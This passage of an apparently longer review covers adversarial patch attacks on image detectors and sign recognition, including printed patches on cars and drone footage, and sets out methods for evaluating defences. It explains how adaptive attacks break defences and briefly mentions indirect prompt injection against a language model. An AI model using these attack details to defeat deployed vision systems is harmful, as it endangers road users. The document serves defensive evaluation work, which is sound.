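The simple test underrated the only defence tested, adversarial training on patches. On Faster R-CNN, training reduced the small patch's success rate by 40% in the simple test (from 73.1% to 43.9%) and by 87% in REAP, the more realistic test (from 39.2% to 5.1%). The attack was also weaker in REAP before any defence was applied. One likely reason for both differences is that the detectors had trained on photographs of real signs, so the artificial signs in the simple test were unfamiliar.

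It is less clear how much the defence lowers accuracy on clean images. Hingun and colleagues report a loss of about 5 points of mAP (AP averaged over the kinds of sign), but their main results show no loss for any of the three detectors.

These results surprised the team, so they checked whether their attack was too weak. It normally used one patch for all signs of the same type. When they made a separate patch for each sign, the attack's success rate rose from 5.1% to 16.0% against the trained Faster R-CNN, and from 0.1% to 2.7% against the trained DINO. They tentatively concluded that the defended detectors were robust, but called for more research before anyone relied on this. The trained DINO also detected signs better with patches than without them. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to some of the patches, in which case a different kind of patch might do more harm.

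### Printed patches seen from the air

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report the most complete failure of a printed attack in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. They attached a patch 4 feet (1.2 metres) square to the roof of a Jeep and laid other patches on the ground. A drone filmed the Jeep driving around a desert property in California, mostly from a height of 400 feet.

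The patches worked well when pasted into digital images. The smaller patches lowered mAP from 45 to 19 and from 71 to 14 on the two most accurate of the four detectors. But in the drone footage, the researchers found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended. They concluded that the real-world threat may be overstated, though they did not claim that every physical attack would fail.

Pasted patches still worked on the desert images, so the scenery did not cause the failure. Some printed patches also worked moderately well in close-up phone photographs, so printing alone did not explain it. The researchers suspected that scale was the cause. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its original size removed its effect.

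The mismatch in scale was large. One detector was trained on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide would measure 48 metres on the ground, and the printed patch was a fortieth of that width. The drone's closer view would have made up for some of the difference, but the team designed only one patch to withstand resizing, and only between half and double its size. The trial shows that an attack can fail badly when its designers don't prepare it for the camera's distance, but it is much weaker evidence about attacks prepared for that distance.

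Woo and Lee report, citing earlier work, that printed patches worked on real cars filmed from about 40 and 60 metres up. A patch on the roof or around the car cut the detector's confidence that an object was there to between 20% and 75% of its usual level. Part of this drop may come from covering the car, since a random pattern on the roof lowered confidence by 29% in the digital test.

The most effective position for the patch also changed. In digital images, patches around the car lowered confidence most, by 85.5%, compared with 72.6% for a patch on the roof. In print, the roof patch generally worked better. Woo and Lee think this is because the roof patch moves with the car, while patches on the ground depend on a precise arrangement that changes with the viewpoint. A defender who relied on the digital results would have prepared for the weaker printed attack.

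Biton and colleagues measured the loss under much easier conditions, with the camera half a metre from objects such as a cup and a toy-sized car. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digitally pasted patch and 0.90 with the same patch in print, so the printed patch had less than a quarter of the pasted patch's effect. However, one detector's confidence in a stop sign fell from 1.00 with the printed patch to 0 when the team used a projector instead and refined the pattern in the physical scene. Although this pattern was projected rather than printed, the result suggests that the loss depends on how the designer prepares the patch.

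#### What can a small trial rule out?

Shrestha and colleagues also printed a patch and photographed it on toy vehicles. In 21 pairs of photographs taken from simulated heights that matched their rendered images, the attack never succeeded. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 21 failures in a row is

(1 − p)²¹

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 13.3%, so the trial cannot rule out the 12.1% success rate the team measured in simulation. The photographs came from only seven camera positions. If each position counts as one observation, the upper limit on p rises to about 35%.

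Many printed trials are even smaller. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports a pilot with four captures. *AdvScene* instead reconstructs a real scene digitally so a researcher can test one fixed patch under many controlled changes of view.

Placing any object in view can change a model's output, which adds to the uncertainty. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulated tests on detectors, an object of the same size without an adversarial pattern accounted for between half and nine tenths of the attack's apparent success. Tests of defences also need a non-adversarial object for comparison, because a defence can react badly to harmless objects, as RECLAIM did to a grey square.

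### Printed patches on commercial cars

Some commercial cars recognise road signs using software that attackers normally cannot inspect. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial system. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four popular car models to see whether such results held more generally.

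The researchers recreated three published attacks that aim to hide a sign, using two publicly available models to design the patches. They drove each car past altered versions of the stop signs or speed-limit signs it could normally recognise, three times for each combination of attack, model, car and sign. In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, which involved the same car and the same stop sign, it worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks on models other than those used to design them.

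The originally reported success rates did not predict which attack would work. One attack with a reported rate of 89.8% failed on every car. RP2 had a reported rate of 18.9%, but one of its two patches fooled the vulnerable car in all three runs. Three failures in a row are also weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible with the attack's true success rate being as high as 63%, by the same calculation as for the toy vehicles.

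#### How a car's memory changes the result

Wang and colleagues showed each of the four cars a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars had stored the sign and still registered it.

To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to succeed at every moment when the car could otherwise recognise the sign. If there are ten such moments and the patch has an independent 90% chance at each, it succeeds at all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Real video frames are not independent, but the example shows how a high success rate per frame can exaggerate the danger. When Wang and colleagues allowed for this kind of memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

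Memory has the opposite effect when an attacker wants the car to see a sign that isn't there. One false recognition may be enough, so a patch with a 10% chance of causing one at each of ten moments would succeed 65% of the time.

Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed, though. The car that did not store signs in memory resisted all six stop-sign patches, and the car fooled by two of them did store signs. Differences between the cars' recognition models probably matter as well.

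### Is the physical threat exaggerated?

Several independent failures support the view that printed patches are fragile. Patches that worked digitally had little or no effect in Hartnett and colleagues' footage and in Biton and colleagues' laboratory, and most attacks on commercial cars failed. A printed patch has to work despite the combined effects of distance, angle, light and the camera, and the attacker often doesn't know which model it will be used against.

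The opposing argument is that an attack may fail only because its designers did not try hard enough. Shrestha and colleagues give an example from simulation. One model looked immune, with an attack success rate of 0.5%, about the same as for an unaltered design. They then found that their search for a harmful pattern had failed to converge. After they fixed the search, the success rate rose to 5.9%, which is still low but shows that the model had looked immune because the attack was faulty.

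Researchers who develop attacks also report strong results with printed patches. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) claims high success rates in real driving scenes, and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that a detector failed to find volunteers wearing printed patches. These researchers have an incentive to show their attacks at their best. But a printed patch also greatly reduced a robot arm's success rate, and two patches reliably fooled a commercial car whose software the researchers could not inspect.

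The evidence supports a limited version of the fragility argument, that a patch designed for one digital setting often fails in another place or on another system. It does not show that a well-prepared patch will fail. An attacker who could test all six stop-sign patches on the vulnerable car would keep one of the two that worked, so the 6.67% average would not apply to that attack.

### What does this mean for a defence tested only on digital images?

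Suppose that a patch pasted into digital images fools an undefended model in 80 of 100 cases, and that a defence reduces this to 20. When the patch is printed, it fools the undefended model in 20 of 100 cases and the defended one in 15. Printing has cut the attack's success rate against the undefended model by three quarters. The defence is also less effective in print, where it prevents only 25% of the failures, compared with 75% on digital images. Someone who looked only at the defended model would see 20 failures on digital images and 15 in print, and might conclude that the defence works better in print.

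The studies of aerial images and commercial cars cannot separate these effects because they did not compare the same system with and without an added defence. They show how much strength an attack can lose, but not what happens to the defence. Physical trials of defences, such as CertVLA's, are often too small to show this either.

If printed patches are usually fragile, a digital test exaggerates how many failures a defence will prevent, but the defence still lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In the example, the defence prevents 60 failures per 100 digital attacks but only 5 per 100 printed ones. If instead the published attacks are weak, a good digital score may also be too optimistic, and a printed trial that reuses the same patches would not reveal this.

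Printing could weaken a defence in ways that have little to do with the attack's strength. A patch finder trained on digitally pasted patches might learn to look for unnaturally sharp edges or colours that don't match the scene's lighting, and a real print may have neither. The camera can also cause a defence to make mistakes outside the patch, as when PAD blacked out people in Zheng and colleagues' printed trial. PatchCleanser avoids the first problem because its proof doesn't depend on what the patch looks like.

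## How should an evaluator measure protection against its cost?

An evaluator cannot tell from a single accuracy figure which attacks a defence stops or how it affects ordinary images. Zheng and colleagues came closest to a full test of patch defences. They tested clean images, conspicuous patches, naturalistic patches and printed patches, but not invisible perturbations.

### Fill in a grid of threats

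A complete test has a row for each threat and a column for each defence, plus one for the undefended model. The accuracy percentages in this example are invented.

| Threat | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95 | 93 | 88 |
| Imperceptible perturbation | 5 | 70 | 60 |
| Conspicuous patch | 10 | 85 | 62 |
| Naturalistic patch | 40 | 42 | 65 |
| Printed patch | 50 | 75 | 70 |

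Defence A has the higher average, 73% compared with 69%, but an average treats the threats as equally common, and attackers don't choose at random. An attacker who knows about Defence A would use a naturalistic patch, where the defence adds only 2 points. The evaluator should therefore report every cell and never combine them into one robustness score. An average can also hide a model's worst results. *MultiRobustBench* tested 16 models under nine attacks at 20 strengths, and according to *Auto-ART*, the models' worst-case robustness across the attacks was below random guessing.

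The grid should also mark which threats each defence claims to stop. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a widely used guide, distinguishes breaking a defence from showing that it fails outside its stated threat model. If a defence against invisible changes fails on a patch, its designers' claim may still be true, but a buyer who expects patches needs to know about the failure.

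A result in one row, good or bad, cannot replace a test in another. Carlini and colleagues warn that robustness to small changes does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. They also thought that a model that is not robust to small changes would almost certainly not be robust to realistic attacks. Patches are an exception, because Wu and colleagues' rectangle training protected face recognition models against eyeglass frames but not against invisible changes.

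The undefended column shows how much of the damage comes from the attack. Without it, an evaluator could mistake the model's ordinary errors for successful attacks, as with the PhysPatch results on RedPhys.

#### Several attacks in one cell

Each cell needs more than one attack, because a defence may stop one patch and miss another of the same kind. Suppose that one attack fools a model on images 1 to 30 out of 100, and another fools it on images 21 to 50. Accuracy is 70% under either attack, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 50 images. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each image on its worst result:

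robust accuracy = average over images of [ min over attacks of (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) ]

This score suits an attacker who can prepare a separate change for every image. An attacker who prints one sticker must choose its design before the camera takes any pictures, so accuracy under the single most damaging patch is the fairer measure. The image-by-image score is a stricter bound.

The printed row needs extra comparisons because printing can weaken the attack and the defence separately. The evaluator should photograph each scene with no print, with an ordinary print and with an adversarial print, then run each photograph through the model with and without the defence. These six results show whether the printed attack works, whether an ordinary print does the same harm, and how much the defence helps.

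### Attack the defence itself

Random testing is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for one deliberately.

The evaluator has to search just as hard, with knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with attacks that ignore the defence to be of very limited use. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography, and assume that the attacker knows how the system works. A defender therefore cannot count a camera's use of JPEG compression as a secret, but may keep a small secret, such as new random numbers for each image, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system.

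#### Why a failed attack proves little

Most attacks use the gradient, which shows how the model's loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. In gradient masking, a defence makes the gradient useless without removing any of the inputs that fool the model. For example, k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image abruptly changes which values are kept, so the gradient no longer guides an attack to inputs that fool the model, although those inputs still exist.

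k-Winners-Take-All was one of the 13 defences that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented. They reduced the accuracy of every defence well below its designers' claim. By then nearly all new defence papers included adaptive attacks, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017, so the problem was no longer that designers skipped this test. Many had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. Their successful attacks were nevertheless simpler than the ones the designers had tried, and used only known tools.

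Several checks from Carlini and colleagues can reveal a faulty attack:

- Doubling the number of steps should not make the attack noticeably more successful. If it does, the attack stopped too early.
- Allowing a larger change should never make the attack less successful. With no limit, it should always succeed. For a patch, this means that accuracy should fall to zero as the patch grows to cover the whole photograph.
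- An attack that uses the model's internals should do better than random patterns and at least as well as an attack that sees only the model's outputs.
- If the defence uses random numbers, the attack should work when the evaluator fixes them.

Passing these checks doesn't prove that the attack is strong, and Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mechanically. But a failed check can still indicate a weak attack. For example, Hingun and colleagues' defended detector found road signs better with patches than without them.

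*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also treats non-adaptive tests as a useful baseline but not as a measure of security, although it concerns a different kind of attack, in which malicious instructions are hidden in material that a language model reads.

#### Purifiers need their own test

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tested how much the measured accuracy of defences that rebuild the image depends on the attack. They used CIFAR-10 and an L-infinity bound of 8/255. The table compares accuracy under BPDA, a common shortcut, with accuracy under attacks that calculate or closely approximate the gradient through the defence.

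| Defence | Accuracy under BPDA (%) | Accuracy under the stronger attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5 | 46.8 |
| GDMP | 75.6 | 24.1 |
| ADP | 66.9 | 33.5 |
| DISCO | 47.2 | 0.0 |

DiffPure's designers used a better method than BPDA, but it still gave 74.4% in Lee and Kim's comparison, almost 28 points too high. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar gap on CIFAR-10, citing 70.64% as DiffPure's original result and 45.83% as the result of a later test.

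The BPDA attack often calculates the gradient as if the filter left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why this works for JPEG and blurring, whose output stays close to the input, but not for diffusion models, which alter even clean images considerably. An evaluator who uses BPDA on both kinds of filter will therefore overestimate the protection that diffusion models give. A fairer comparison uses the strongest attack the evaluator can find for each defence, because using the same attack on all of them can favour one.

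Lee and Kim recommend an attack that follows the gradient through the whole purifier and averages over its random noise. If this needs too much memory, they suggest using a version of the purifier with fewer steps. They used 200 attack steps and averaged 20 noise samples at each step. Lin and colleagues' adaptive attack on the shopping agent used only 60 steps and two samples. The computation required explains such compromises, but *ADBM* (2024) argues that a reliable evaluation is worth it because it avoids a false sense of security.

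The stronger attack also showed that SODEF, a defence that does not use a diffusion model, made the network it was protecting less accurate. The network was 49.3% accurate with SODEF and 53.7% accurate without it.

Even a strong attack within a norm bound covers only one row of the grid. *TARO* (2026) reports results for DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth changes and limits them by a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm. On CIFAR-10, a version of DiffPure was 0.0% accurate under this attack, while the paper's own new purifier, also called TARO, was 90.1% accurate. The history of the 13 defences is a good reason to wait for someone else to attack TARO before trusting that figure.

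#### What to do with a proof

If a defence has a proof of robustness, the evaluator should report both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under the best attack is an upper bound.

Comparing defences only by their scores under attack would undervalue certified ones. When Zheng and colleagues placed one conspicuous patch in each scene, a YOLOv3 detector scored 32.2 AP without a defence, 69.2 with the certified ObjectSeeker and 87.4 with NutNet. But NutNet has no proof, so an untried attack could still lower its score, while ObjectSeeker's proof covers every attack within its limits.

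### Put harmless stickers in the clean test

Most collections of clean photographs contain few objects that resemble a patch, so testing a defence on them can miss its most common mistakes. Real streets and shops contain such objects, including stickers, posters, logos and patterned clothing. Testing RECLAIM only in ordinary scenes would have missed most of the harm it did when a plain grey square was in view.

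For each adversarial patch, the clean test should include harmless objects of the same size in the same place. A good match for a naturalistic patch is an unaltered picture of a dog, and a good match for a noisy patch is a shuffled copy of it. The evaluator should also photograph real objects, such as a shop window full of posters or a person in a striped shirt. The evaluator should report results for scenes with and without these objects in separate rows, since a warehouse robot may rarely pass a poster, while a city bus passes hundreds a day.

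Averages over all clean images have a similar weakness. If a test contains equal numbers of 16 kinds of road sign, an average loss of 1 point could mean 1 point on every kind, or 16 points on stop signs and none on the others. The evaluator should therefore report losses by class and by conditions such as distance, weather and light. Systems that detect people also need a breakdown by group, because NIST warns of a trade-off between robustness and fairness guarantees.

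Carlini and colleagues suggest testing defences claimed to improve general robustness on images that have been rotated, shifted, made noisy or altered to simulate common kinds of damage. The designers should not train the defence on these changes, or the results will no longer indicate how it handles unfamiliar conditions.

### Use the same images, and enough of them

Suppose that a model labels 90% of 200 clean images correctly. The 95% margin of error is

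1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.042

or about 4 points. If the defended model then scores 87% on a different set of 200 images, the margin for the difference between the two scores is about 6 points. The evaluator could easily miss a real cost of 3 points.

Running both models on the same images removes much of this uncertainty, because images that both models get right, or both get wrong, no longer affect the comparison. Only changed results matter. Let b be the number of images that the defence spoils, r the number it rescues and n the total. The margin for the cost is then

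1.96 × √(b + r − (b − r)²/n) / n

Suppose a defence is tested on 200 images. If it turns six correct answers wrong and corrects none, accuracy falls by 3 points, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 5.4. If it turns eight wrong and corrects two, the drop is still 3 points, but the interval widens to −0.1 to 6.1. A defence that changes more answers therefore needs a larger test to measure the same drop as precisely.

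Lin and colleagues' results show the same pattern. On the same 200 clean pages, JPEG at quality 60 and the weaker version of the Divide-and-Conquer purifier each reduced performance by 3.0 points, but the interval was 1.0 to 5.5 for JPEG and −0.3 to 6.5 for Divide-and-Conquer. Because the second interval includes zero, this version of Divide-and-Conquer may not have reduced performance at all.

To reduce the margin to 1 point, an evaluator would need about 1,900 images if the defence changes the result on 5% of them. If the two models were tested on separate sets of images, each set would need about 7,800. Breaking results down by class also requires more images. If 200 images cover ten classes equally, each class has only 20, and the margin for an accuracy of 90% is about 13 points. The evaluator should collect extra images of the classes where mistakes matter most, and choose those classes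 before seeing the results, because one class in a long list may appear to lose accuracy just by chance.

#### False alarms add up

Some defences raise an alarm or cover part of the image when they detect a patch. At 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame produces

0.01 × 30 × 60 = 18

false alarms a minute. Reducing this to one an hour requires a rate of about one in 108,000 frames. Even if the frames were independent, the evaluator would need about three hours of video without a false alarm to show this with 95% confidence. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the test should cover many different places instead of one long stretch of road.

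False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. If one frame in 10,000 contains a patch, a detector that catches 81% of patches with a false-alarm rate of 1% will average about 100 false alarms and fewer than one correct alarm for every 10,000 frames, so an operator would soon learn to ignore it.

The system could wait until it has detected a patch in five frames in a row. At 30 frames a second, this delays the response by more than a tenth of a second. Waiting would filter out brief false alarms, but not a poster that looks like a patch in every frame.

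### Compare defences at equal clean cost

Nearly every defence has a setting that controls its strength, such as compression quality or noise level. Lee and Kim varied the number of noise-adding steps in a purifier from 30 to 300. Clean accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, while robust accuracy rose at first. A designer who reports only one setting could choose the one that makes the defence look best.

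An evaluator should test many settings of each defence and plot clean accuracy on one axis against robust accuracy on the other. This gives a curve for each defence, with a separate graph for each kind of attack. There is no reason to use a setting if another is better on both axes. Where two curves cross, the better choice depends on how much clean accuracy the user can give up.

To compare defences, Lin and colleagues picked the strongest version of each simple filter that reduced clean accuracy by no more than Divide-and-Conquer did.

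| Defence | Clean cost (points) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Clean cost on new pages (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 1.0 |
| Colours reduced to 3 bits | 3.0 | 36.7 | 1.5 |
| Noise, 8/255 | 2.5 | 30.0 | −1.1 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, levels 0.4 and 0.2 | 3.0 | 87.5 | 1.0 |

The purifier was more than twice as accurate as any of the simple filters against an attacker who didn't know the defence, and all four reduced accuracy on clean images by nearly the same amount. The last column shows why an evaluator should choose the settings on one set of images and measure the loss of clean accuracy on another. All four losses were smaller on 200 new pages, and noise appeared to improve accuracy slightly, probably by chance.

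The evaluator has to adapt the attack to each setting of the defence, because an attack prepared only for mild compression would make strong filtering look more effective than it is.

If a defence rejects suspicious images, the setting is usually its rejection threshold. Carlini and colleagues suggest a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless images rejected change with the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more harmless images.

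### Measure the finished task

Accuracy matters because the system acts on its answers. Zheng and colleagues found that the defence that located patches most precisely did not protect detectors best. The test should therefore record outcomes, such as whether the car stopped, the robot finished its task or the agent bought the right product.

These outcomes depend on the whole system, so the evaluator has to test the defence with the model it will protect. NutNet had the highest average AP in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, but it did not help the detector YOLOv7. With patches in view, YOLOv7 scored 65.1 without a defence, and averaged 63.7 with NutNet and 77.7 with NAPGuard.

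An evaluator should report each defence's worst result in its own column, because an attacker who can try several patches will look for the combination of detector and attack with the lowest score. NutNet and PAD had nearly the same average AP, but PAD's lowest score for any combination was almost 15 points below NutNet's.

#### Delay

Even an accurate defence may be useless if it takes too long. A car moving at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres a second, so it would travel more than 400 metres in the 30 seconds that PAD needs to process one image, but less than 1.4 metres in the time that NutNet needs. Faster hardware would shorten both delays, so the evaluator should measure delay on the computer that the system will use.

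Speed can also change which version of a defence is worth using. The original 200-step version of Divide-and-Conquer took 45.57 seconds to purify one copy of a shopping page. Lin and colleagues' four-step version took 1.05 seconds, with the same measured loss of performance on clean inputs and nearly the same accuracy under attack.

An evaluator should report the longest delays as well as the average, because a patch can increase the computation a masking defence needs. In a simulated robot test, the scene should keep moving while the defence computes.

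### Work out how common attacks must be

Carlini and colleagues point out that if attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. To make this more precise, let c be the points of clean accuracy that the defence loses and g the points of accuracy it gains under attack. Let p be the share of inputs that attackers alter, and L the harm of an error under attack relative to an ordinary error.

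The defence does harm on the share 1 − p of inputs that nobody attacks and good on the share p. It is worth using when

p × L × g > (1 − p) × c

Solving for p gives the break-even rule:

p > c / (c + L × g)

| Clean cost c | Gain g | Relative harm L | Break-even share p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 23% |
| 3 | 60 | 1 | 4.8% |
| 3 | 10 | 100 | 0.3% |

A weak defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs by 3 points and raises it on attacked inputs by 10 is worthwhile only if attackers alter almost a quarter of all inputs. If an error under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, that threshold falls to 0.3%. The harm might be this unequal if an attacker can cause a crash and ordinary errors only cause unnecessary braking.

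The rule also shows why the clean test should include harmless objects. RECLAIM gained about 53 points under the main attack and lost 1.25 points in ordinary scenes. With L = 1, it would be worth using if attackers altered more than 2.3% of scenes. If an object like the grey square were always in view, the loss would be 8.75 points and the threshold would rise to 14%.

#### The share of attacks is hard to know

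Few organisations can estimate p. NIST describes a commercial detector that uses image recognition to find phishing web pages. Among the 4,600 samples that the detector marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, or 2.2%. This rate covers only the uncertain samples, not everything the detector examined. The attackers had also cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating a harmful pattern, so the rate is little help in estimating how often adversarial patches occur.

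NIST also reports that ID.me, a face recognition service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. An evaluator cannot calculate p from this count either without the total number of checks. The attempts included masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people, which a defence against patches would not necessarily stop.

The evaluator can still calculate the break-even share and ask whether p could plausibly be that high. If it clearly couldn't, the defence isn't worth using. If the break-even share lies within the plausible range for p, the choice depends on how much harm an attack could do.

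#### Attackers respond

Both p and g change once the defence is in use. Suppose a filter lowers accuracy by 3 points on unattacked images and raises it by 60 points on images from attackers who don't know about the filter. The break-even share is then 4.8%. If attackers learn about the filter and the gain falls to 10 points, the break-even share rises to 23%. The evaluator should therefore use the gain measured under an adaptive attack.

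Attackers may also switch to another kind of attack. The rule can include several, each with its own share and gain:

L × (p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + …) > (1 − p₁ − p₂ − …) × c

In the invented grid, Defence A loses 2 points on clean images but gains 75 against conspicuous patches and 2 against naturalistic ones. If attackers alter 3% of inputs with conspicuous patches and L is 1, the left side is 2.25 and the right side is 1.94, so the defence is worth using. If they switch to naturalistic patches, the left side falls to 0.06 and the defence is no longer worth using.

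An attacker's response can also favour the defender. If the defence makes some attackers give up, the rule understates the defence's value because it counts only the attacks that still take place.

### What do current standards ask for?

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), supports the main steps of this procedure. It calls for testing defences against strong adaptive attacks and describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent. It is meant to provide a common language for other standards and future practice guides, so it is not itself a test standard. When NIST released an earlier version in January 2024, it described the guidelines as voluntary.

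In a separate presentation, NIST argued that organisations cannot maximise accuracy and adversarial robustness at the same time, so they have to accept trade-offs and set priorities for each system and use. The break-even rule is one way to make such a priority explicit, because the organisation has to put a number on L.

ETSI, a European standards organisation, has a formal standard called *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). In *A world first*, ETSI describes it as minimum security requirements for the whole life of an AI system and names adversarial attacks among the threats it addresses. According to the catalogue of EVS (2025), the Estonian standards body, the standard covers systems with deep neural networks but is not meant for academics who build AI systems only for research. Since the standard covers AI systems of all kinds, a team that follows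 it would probably still have to decide how large a patch to test, how close the camera may come and how much loss of clean accuracy to accept.
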